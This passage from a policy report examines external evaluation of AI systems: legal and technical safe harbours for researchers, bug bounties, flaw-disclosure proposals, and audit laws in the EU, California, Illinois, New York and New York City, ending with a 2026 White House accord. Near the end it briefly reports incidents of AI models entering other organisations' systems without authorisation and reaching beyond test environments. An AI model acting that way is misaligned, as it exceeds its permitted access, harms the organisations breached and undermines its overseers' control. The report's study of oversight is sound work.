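Longpre and colleagues ask developers for both kinds of promise. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue anyone who researches its systems in good faith and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the copyright act, and waive any conflicting terms of service. A developer can give up only its own claims, so researchers could still face prosecution, for instance if they got an image generator to produce illegal pictures.

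The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise those who follow the rules, give anyone it suspends a transparent appeal, and reinstate them if their work was in good faith. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company.

To apply this promise, someone has to distinguish researchers from people who only claim to be. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vet applicants and take responsibility for any misuse by those they approve. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's data. A developer could still undermine the arrangement by choosing only a few friendly partners. A developer that insists on deciding alone could publish its criteria and give reasons when it rejects someone, so that outsiders can at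 least see whom it refuses.

In March 2024 the team published an open letter supporting safe harbours for third-party evaluators, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to Stanford HAI. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend them in their report for California.

### What developers now promise

OpenAI changed its policy after reading a draft of the proposal. As of July 2024, OpenAI's bug bounty rules extended its safe harbour to "model issues research", which should cover testing ChatGPT's answers for bias.

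In its bug bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, but reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide who qualifies. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the company doesn't have this power. The rules also put model responses out of scope, so it isn't clear that the promise covers bias tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also excludes problems with models' answers and adversarial testing of models, although the company invites people to report safety problems by email.

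The table compares these policies with those that Stanford HAI described at Google, Meta and Cohere in February 2025.

| Developer | Legal protection | Does it cover a test for biased answers? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | Safe harbour for security and "model issues" research | Probably |
| Anthropic (2026) | No legal action, if Anthropic judges the work to be in good faith | Unclear, because model responses are out of scope |
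| Google (2025) | Protection for security research | No |
| Meta (2025) | Protection for security research, if Meta judges the work to be in good faith | No |
| Cohere (2025) | No explicit promise, but its policy allows stress tests and adversarial attacks | It allows some tests but doesn't rule out a lawsuit |

Protection from account bans is less developed. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic's 2026 rules contain no promise to keep a researcher's account open or restore it.

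In January 2026 HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, which its clients can adopt if they want to go further (HackerOne 2026). The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* commits a company to waive conflicting terms, not to sue, and to confirm a researcher's good faith if someone else sues. It covers any "unintended outcome" of a system, which is broad enough to include bias. But it doesn't provide for appeals against account bans, and a company can authorise research only on its own systems, so a researcher testing a shop's chatbot that runs on another company's model might need the commitment from both companies. CyberScoop reported at the launch that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their research programmes.

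### Why bug bounties seldom pay for bias

The largest developers offer bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, but mostly for flaws that an attacker could use. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that alters a victim's account or data, but nothing for problems with what its models say. Google thinks a bounty is the wrong format for those problems and asks users to report them within its products. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a method that reliably gets past Anthropic's safeguards and extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

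OpenAI (2026) came closer to covering societal harms in March, when it opened a bounty for safety problems that aren't security flaws. The listed categories, which don't include bias, are agents that strangers can hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's own information, and ways around its account controls. OpenAI may also reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to user harm, but only if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

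That condition explains much of the exclusion. OpenAI's older rules state that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A programmer can often fix a security hole with a few lines of code, and anyone can check that it is gone. Bias is usually a difference in rates, which may have several causes and may shrink without disappearing. A bounty normally goes to the first person who reports a bug. If two teams find that a chatbot serves speakers of Indian English badly, one by asking about jackets and the other about medicines, it is hard to tell whether they have found the same bug. And since almost anyone can get a chatbot to say something offensive, a company that paid for each example would soon have more reports than it could review.

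These are good reasons not to pay for single offensive answers, but a developer could pay for a measured pattern. OpenAI already uses a statistical threshold for hijacked agents, which must misbehave at least 50% of the time to qualify. The failure that Harvey and colleagues found in Rufus when prompts left out "to be" would have exceeded that threshold, and retraining could plausibly have fixed it. A developer could set a minimum number of prompts and a minimum gap between groups, and pay more for a report that identifies the cause.

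### One finding and three developers

Longpre and Appel summarise a follow-up paper with 34 authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes a way to report any kind of flaw. The proposal has three parts: a standard report form, a disclosure programme at each developer that accepts reports of more than security flaws, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that passes reports to everyone affected. A hypothetical case shows how they would work together.

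A university team tests an app that advises people about their symptoms. It submits 400 descriptions of emergencies in standard English and 400 in Indian English. The app fails to recommend urgent care for 16 of the standard English descriptions (4%) and 48 of the Indian English ones (12%). Allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between 4 and 12 percentage points. The app runs on developer A's model. The team tries the same descriptions on models from developers B and C and finds a similar gap in B's but none in C's.

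A team that finds a flaw in a model currently has to work out whom to tell, because the flaw also affects every company that builds on the model. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this difficulty at the Stanford HAI workshop. Anthropic asks people who find a security flaw in several companies' services to report it to each company separately. According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers tell only one developer or nobody.

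Under the proposal, the team fills in one form with the versions of the app and models, the dates, the prompts, the failure rates and their margins of error, and any policy that the flaw violates, such as developer A's rule against discrimination. The centre sends the form to the app's maker, developers A and B, the cloud services that host the models, and the health regulator, but not to developer C, because its model passed.

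The app's maker can act within days, for example by showing an emergency number whenever someone mentions chest pain. Developer A repeats the test, confirms the gap and starts retraining, which takes months. Developer B objects that software wrote the dialect prompts, so the team collects real messages from consenting speakers of Indian English and finds a smaller gap that is still too large to be chance. When the waiting period ends, the centre publishes the report with the replies.

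The centre couldn't force anyone to fix the flaw, but developer B could no longer claim that it hadn't been told. Filing a single report would also save the team from negotiating with several companies. The proposal borrows its waiting period from software security, where early publicity can help attackers. Publicising biased answers usually wouldn't help an attacker, and patients who don't know about the gap may go on trusting the app, so the centre should publish such findings sooner. The form also suits only flaws that someone else can reproduce, so it would be little use to a person who learns that a contractor underpays its content moderators.

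### Misuse, careless claims and notice

Longpre and colleagues argue that protection under a safe harbour would depend on what a person did. A researcher would have to obey the law, avoid harming users, report the flaw promptly and, if challenged, justify their conduct in court. These conditions address an objection a developer might raise, that a safe harbour would protect the people the developer's rules are meant to stop, such as someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon who claims to be testing the safeguards. Someone who had sold the instructions would fail the conditions and could still be sued.

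The reply is convincing for lawsuits, which a court decides after the event. It is weaker for account suspensions, because someone exempt from suspension could do damage before anyone reviewed the case. That risk is a reason to vet people who want to test for dangerous information, but a poor reason to restrict most bias audits, which can use questions that any customer might ask. A developer could protect these auditors' accounts from suspension and keep all its filters on.

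Facebook objected to the Ad Observatory partly on privacy grounds, and the proposal includes privacy conditions. Researchers may not deliberately open other people's data, and if they come across any, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. An audit that uses invented users can easily meet these conditions.

Careless claims are harder to prevent. A team might try 20 prompts in each of two dialects, get three failures in one and one in the other, and announce that a chatbot discriminates, although a gap that small could easily be due to chance. HackerOne's definition of good faith covers how researchers behave and how they use the information, but not whether their conclusions are right. The flaw report would help because it includes failure rates that others can check. Advance notice would also let a developer point out a mistake before publication, as Anthropic might have done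 with the voting test. Some wrong claims would still be published, but a developer can respond by publishing its own figures.

Telling a developer about a flaw before publishing it protects the public only if the researcher doesn't then need the developer's permission to publish. Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and under OpenAI's 2024 rules, the company aims to authorise disclosure within the same time. Anthropic's 2026 rules bar researchers from disclosing anything until they have the company's written confirmation, and set no deadline for it. The delay may protect customers while engineers fix a security flaw. But if a developer applied the same rule to findings of bias, it could hold back an evaluation it hadn't commissioned as easily as one it had paid for.

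## Laws that require disclosure or outside assessment

Unlike a researcher who tests a system without permission, a legislature can require the developer to run an evaluation, hire an outsider to check it, or publish the result. By December 2026 several legislatures had done so, but mostly for catastrophic risks such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The European Union's AI Act also covers some societal impacts. The American law that deals most directly with a societal impact addresses bias in hiring, and it applies to employers, not developers.

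| Law and status | Who must act | Impacts covered | Must the assessor be independent? | Are results public? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | Developers, with more duties for the most capable models | Energy use; for the most capable models, also risks to health, safety, rights and society | Not under the Act; usually under its Code of Practice | A summary of the training data, and sometimes of the risk reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
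| EU AI Act, fundamental rights assessments (from December 2027) | Public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Fundamental rights | No | A summary, if a public authority uses the system | Set by each member state |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophic risk | No | Yes, in summary | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (criteria due by January 2028, registration from January 2029) | The state and AI auditors | Any risk for SB 813; compliance with state law for AB 1405 | Yes | No | Loss of designation or registration |
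| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophic risk | No | Yes, in summary | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, audits from January 2028) | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophic risk | Yes | A summary and a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York City Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | Employers and employment agencies | Bias by sex, race and ethnicity in hiring and promotion | Yes | A summary | $500, then $1,500 per violation |

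### What Europe asks of developers

The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. It requires their developers to publish a summary of the training data, adopt a copyright policy, and write technical documentation. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to write the documentation unless the model is among the most capable.

The documentation must include the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers give the documentation on request to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, or to national authorities, and both must protect the company's confidential information. Developers should therefore already have the figure that outsiders try to estimate from chips and running time, but the public has no right to see it. The standard form covers the energy used in training but not the total used to answer users, so even officials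 may not learn a service's full footprint.

The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, so discrimination could in principle qualify. But the Act lets developers do the evaluation themselves.

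The requirement to involve outsiders comes from the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or by other means. Most leading Western developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. The second is for a developer that looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. That developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception could apply often because so few evaluators are available, and a developer that offers poor pay or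 little access is less likely to find a qualified one.

The Code also limits what the evaluators must look for. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Harmful manipulation could cover an attempt to sway an election. The Code lists other risks for developers to consider, including risks to privacy, non-discrimination, public mental health, the environment and democracy, but each developer decides whether any of these is a systemic risk of its own model. If a developer decides that discrimination isn't a systemic risk, the Code doesn't require an outsider to test for it.

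After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, unless the first exception applies. They may not sue these evaluators or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues asked for, and include a firm deadline that Anthropic's bug bounty rules lack. They cover only people whom the developer has accepted as evaluators of systemic risk, so a team that tests a chatbot for bias without an invitation is not protected.

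The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the API or to the source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. For a company with worldwide sales of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

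The power to appoint experts may matter more than the fines, because a developer can neither choose the experts nor drop them after a bad report. The Commission can use this power only to check compliance when documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It couldn't appoint someone to study moderators' pay, which the Act doesn't regulate.

The Act also covers organisations that use AI systems. Before a public body first uses a system that the Act classes as high-risk, such as one that decides who gets welfare benefits, it must usually assess the effect on fundamental rights. The same rule applies to private companies that provide public services, lenders that score people's credit, and insurers that price life or health cover. The assessment has to describe who will be affected, how they could be harmed, who will oversee the system and how people can complain.

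These assessments come closer to society-level evaluation than anything the Act requires of developers, because they start from a particular use and the people it affects. But the organisation assesses its own plan and may rely on an earlier assessment by the system's developer. The duty was to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027, along with most other rules on high-risk systems.

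### Three state laws about catastrophe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

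Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, which they did in 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires frameworks and reports similar to California's. Neither state requires developers to hire an auditor.

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The requirement is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all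 the material it reasonably needs, though the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the premises and take no notes.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the nature of each redaction as far as it safely can. The developer makes the redactions, and state officials also receive a redacted copy, so they may be unable to check whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that a developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to arrange the audit, and up to $3 million for each later one.

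The audit covers compliance with the law, which mostly means whether the developer published a framework, followed it and described its risks honestly. Because developers write their own frameworks, a developer that promises little and keeps good records could pass more easily than one that makes ambitious promises and has a few lapses.

None of the three laws covers ordinary societal impacts. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A hiring model that rejected a million qualified people because of their dialect would meet none of these conditions.

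Even so, the laws could influence what developers publish about other subjects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that developers may meet many of the reporting duties through their existing system cards. A legislature that wanted figures on energy or bias could therefore require them in a document that companies already have to produce.

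Developers themselves have asked for narrow audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators, quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would let evaluators publish almost anything that isn't confidential, including disagreements with the company, and suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators. Those terms would work just as well for a study of bias or wellbeing, but the proposal doesn't require one.

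### California's voluntary auditors

California has repeatedly considered compulsory audits and dropped them. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year. Lawmakers also removed audits from a bill on biased AI in health care and from a law on companion chatbots, designed to act as friends or partners. An earlier version of a bill to protect children from such chatbots also included audits, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill. As of July 2026, the committee had found no enacted California law requiring an independent audit of an AI system. Several of these bills dealt with bias or users' wellbeing, so the state came closer to requiring evaluations of societal impacts than its enacted laws show.

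The two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 regulate auditors instead. SB 813 creates the independent verification organization, or IVO. The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must describe their qualifications and their proposed tests and methods. The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

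Under the law, IVOs assess "the risks posed by an AI system or model", not only catastrophic ones, and the agency can consult consumer and labour groups about its criteria. The agency could therefore designate an organisation that specialises in discrimination or the treatment of data workers, if one applied and someone wanted to hire it. No developer has to hire an IVO, and the press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary.

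AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or carries out such an audit must first join a public registry (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The rule probably doesn't affect uninvited researchers like those who tested Rufus, because they examine a product's answers rather than the company's controls.

Both laws let a company pay for its own assessment. An IVO can charge market rates but can't accept a fee that depends on its findings, and it must remain free from the client's control. A registered auditor can accept reasonable pay but can't audit its own work or assign anyone to the audit who had a major role in the client's relevant work within the past 12 months. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with the client while they work on the audit. Lawmakers removed a provision that would also have barred them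 from taking such a job for a year afterwards. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

These rules address direct conflicts of interest but let the client choose the auditor. The old rules for pollution auditors in Gujarat also let clients choose, and California's could fail in the same way if developers learn which auditors are lenient.

The public will also see little of what the auditors find. Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must describe any gaps in its access or evidence, but the report goes to the audited company, which has no duty to publish it. IVOs must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding, but not on the systems they assessed. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the state's website, though a customer who hasn't seen the audit is unlikely to know of any. The agency can then remove the auditor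 from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

### The presumption of reasonable care

When lawmakers first turned SB 813 into an AI bill in 2025, it offered developers a much larger reward for seeking outside assessment. The Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI systems. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, certification would have given the developer an affirmative defence, which is a ground for defeating the claim.

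Lawmakers soon weakened this to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified system had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. Claimants in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption's added effect would have depended on what evidence courts required to overcome it. But it would have given developers' lawyers a strong opening argument and probably discouraged some weaker claims.

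The presumption was meant to give developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme. A developer that commissions an independent study risks producing evidence against itself, and the presumption would have offset some of that risk. Supporters could also argue that courts judge AI cases slowly and without much technical knowledge, whereas a specialised certifier could set clear expectations in advance.

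Critics objected that the bill would put injured people at a disadvantage. A claimant would have needed evidence to overcome the certificate, and the developer would have held most of it. The developer would also have chosen and paid its certifier. Protection in court makes a lenient certificate more valuable, so certifiers competing for clients would have had a stronger reason to be lenient. The bill would have required the Attorney General to set conflict-of-interest rules and certifiers to withdraw certificates from systems that no longer met the requirements, but developers would still have paid their certifiers.

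The presumption would have done little to encourage the study of societal impacts. It applied only to personal injury and property damage, and the certifiers' plans had to address dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and malign persuasion. A developer would have gained no protection by finding out whether its chatbot served speakers of some dialects badly or how its contractors treated content moderators.

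Lawmakers deleted the presumption when they renamed the certifiers IVOs and moved their approval to a proposed state commission, which they later dropped. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant in court "but not conclusive". A developer can still use a good audit to show that it took care, and presumably a claimant can use a bad one to show that it didn't. That is fairer to claimants, but it gives a developer that fears a bad result little reason to volunteer for an audit.

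### The federal draft

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would make large developers hire a federally licensed IVO and undergo an audit every six months. The IVO would check whether the developer followed its own framework, as in Illinois, and also whether the framework was adequate. It would judge adequacy by whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This judgment would be more useful to the public than a finding that a company kept its promises, but it is much harder to make because there is no agreed way to weigh medical discoveries against a small chance of an engineered epidemic.

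To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. A developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff, and the IVO would have to disclose any material limits on its access in its report. A developer that broke the audit rules could owe up to $1 million a day. If it went a year without an audit, it could owe $365 million, over 100 times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

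Under the draft, the public would learn less than in Illinois. Each report would go to a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The center would publish only aggregate findings, so a customer couldn't tell which developer had done badly.

The federal draft would shield auditors from lawsuits, whereas California's early bill would have shielded certified developers. Under the draft, someone hurt in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade more organisations to enter a field with few evaluators, but it would also weaken one of their reasons to be thorough. To keep them careful, the draft relies mainly on the threat of losing their licence. The center would have to revoke an IVO's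 licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be too dangerous.

For effects on jobs, the draft provides for research programmes and voluntary sharing of company data on AI use, rather than compulsory audits. Better employment data would help economists who study AI, especially if they could link the data to companies' decisions to adopt AI. But companies would decide what to contribute, and those that had replaced many workers might prefer not to share their data.

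The draft would also block states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This would probably suspend the Illinois audit. It would not affect rules on how organisations use AI after its release, such as New York City's hiring law, so states and cities could still require evaluations of many societal impacts. The audit rules themselves would also expire after three years.

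A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes as drawn from the draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill keeps the independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk and has five original cosponsors, including Trahan. Congress had not passed either measure by early December.

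### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool recommends 90 of 300 men (30%) and 63 of 300 women (21%), the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum or require them to fix the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

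In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these disclosures. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

Most of the others may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to explain that decision to anyone. Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean that the employer uses no such tool, uses one outside the rules, or is ignoring the law.

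Employers' discretion could also distort the audits they publish. Nearly all the audits Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer that got a bad result could also have changed how it used the score, or reconsidered whether the law applied, and posted nothing. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 30 find a ratio below 0.8. If 25 of those 30 decide that the law doesn't cover them and everyone else publishes, 70 of the 75 published audits, or 93%, will report ratios of at least 0.8. The law would then work much like voluntary disclosure, in which the public sees mainly good results.

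Weak enforcement made it safer to publish nothing. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported that the city department responsible for the law relied mainly on complaints to enforce it, and had received two about these tools in the two years to June 2025. The city's hotline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls. Even with a working hotline, many cases would go unreported, because candidates who never get a notice may not know that software scored their applications.

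The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These were only potential because the staff faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers, but the difference suggests that the department's review wasn't thorough.

The fines can be large if the city imposes them, because each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe about $546,500. But if its chance of paying were one in a thousand, its expected loss would be about $550, surely less than the price of an audit. Raising the maximum fine would have changed little while penalties remained so unlikely.

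New York City's experience isn't a fair test of every mandate, because the city has to find relevant tools among thousands of employers. Illinois will apply its audit rule to a handful of very large developers that officials can identify from computing power and revenue. But a law on bias, wellbeing or effects on workers would often have to cover systems in the places where people use them, and officials would then have the same trouble finding them as New York City does.

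### Writing a rule about dialect

None of these laws would clearly require Amazon to find out whether Rufus, its shopping assistant, gives worse answers to people who write in Singaporean English. The state laws cover catastrophes, and New York City's law covers hiring. In Europe, Amazon might have to consider discrimination if the model behind Rufus were powerful enough, but it could decide that the risk wasn't systemic. A shopping assistant also doesn't count as high-risk there, so nobody would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

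A legislature that wanted to know how well chatbots handle different dialects would have to require companies to test them as well as publish the results. A duty only to publish existing results can discourage a company from testing, as Polinsky and Shavell showed. For any chatbot with more than, say, 10 million monthly users in the country, the law could require the company to measure error rates in several common dialects once a year and after each major update. A threshold based on users is easier to check than New York City's criterion, which depends on how much weight someone gives a score. Companies would still dispute how to count users, but a regulator could settle that from their records.

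The rule would also have to set how much control the company has over the test method. The company could train the chatbot on the prompts if the rule fixed them in advance, but if the company controlled the whole method, it could choose the dialects it expected the chatbot to handle well. A regulator could avoid both problems by publishing the list of dialects and having the evaluator write new prompts each year.

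If a law required a company to test how its system handles different dialects, the company could choose and pay the evaluator, provided it had to publish the prompts and the error rate for each group, because universities can repeat such a test. If a law required an evaluation of moderators' pay, someone other than the company should choose the evaluator, who would need a legal right to see contracts and speak to workers. The results of both evaluations could be public, since neither would help anyone build a weapon.

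Finally, someone would have to check that companies comply. New York City's department relied on complaints, but most of the people affected couldn't know they had grounds for one. A regulator could instead test a random sample of chatbots each year and compare its results with the published ones, like the back-checks in Gujarat. Requiring every company to file a form, even if only to claim an exemption, would also help. A missing form would then be a plain violation, and officials could review the exemption claims.

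### The case against mandates

Many people who want outside evaluation still doubt that governments should require it now, partly because the methods are immature. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. A law could lock in a poor test for years. Companies would then compete to pass it, and customers might take a pass as proof that a system was fair.

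There may also be nobody qualified to do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law requires an audit from a profession that doesn't yet exist. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, California business groups similarly called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and noted that it lacked standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. If a law requires audits before there are enough competent auditors, developers may hire whoever is available.

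Supporters can reply that the profession won't develop without clients. Illinois gave developers and auditors about 18 months before the duty begins, and California will have criteria for IVOs by the same date. That may be enough time to train people to check a company's records against its framework, but probably not to settle how to measure whether a chatbot makes people lonelier. A legislature should therefore be slower to require a pass mark for that kind of study than to require access for researchers.

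A mandate can also turn evaluation into paperwork. An auditor with a checklist may confirm that a company has a policy on bias without checking whether its product treats people fairly. Under New York City's law, an employer can publish a bad impact ratio, change nothing and still comply. The Illinois audit could also become a formality if developers respond by promising less in their frameworks. Requiring a measured outcome, such as an error rate for each group, reduces this risk more than requiring a process, though a company can still neglect whatever the rule doesn't measure.

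Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. A $200,000 audit would take 0.04% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 4% for one that earns $5 million. The state laws on catastrophic risk largely avoid this problem by applying their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The same threshold would work less well for bias, because a small company's hiring tool can reject many people. A legislature could instead exempt tools that affect few people, or pay for a shared test that small companies can run cheaply.

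Companies that operate in many places also face different rules in each. TechNet, an industry group that opposed SB 813, told the committee that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own schemes and that developers could face conflicting definitions of best practice. States can reduce the problem by accepting each other's audits. Illinois already allows a developer to comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if one exists, and SB 813 requires California's agency to avoid duplication where practicable. A single national rule would be simpler still, but if it covered only catastrophic risk and blocked broader state laws, part of the savings for companies would come from leaving other harms unexamined.

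These objections don't apply equally to every impact. Existing methods are enough to measure electricity use or report what a contractor pays its moderators, and a large developer could publish both figures at little cost. Yet the EU lets developers withhold the energy figure from the public, and none of the laws in the table requires anyone to disclose moderators' pay.

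## Voluntary commitments, standards and market pressure

Six AI companies have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, though no law obliges them to. The Illinois audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028. Evaluators and accountants are also writing standards for outside assessments, and customers, insurers, investors and public rankings can put pressure on developers to disclose more. Most of these efforts concern safety and security, but a few also cover societal impacts.

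### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI of every kind. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company committed itself to four layers of control:

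1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also has to keep its models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
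4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents explain the concern with hacking. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

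The auditor checks the company's controls, which is a narrower job than finding out how its products affect people. Suppose a signatory's chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in Indian English. The auditor would have no reason to look for this unless the company already had a control for unequal performance. A company could add one, because the areas the accord lists are only examples. But bias, labour, energy use and users' wellbeing don't appear in any of the four layers.

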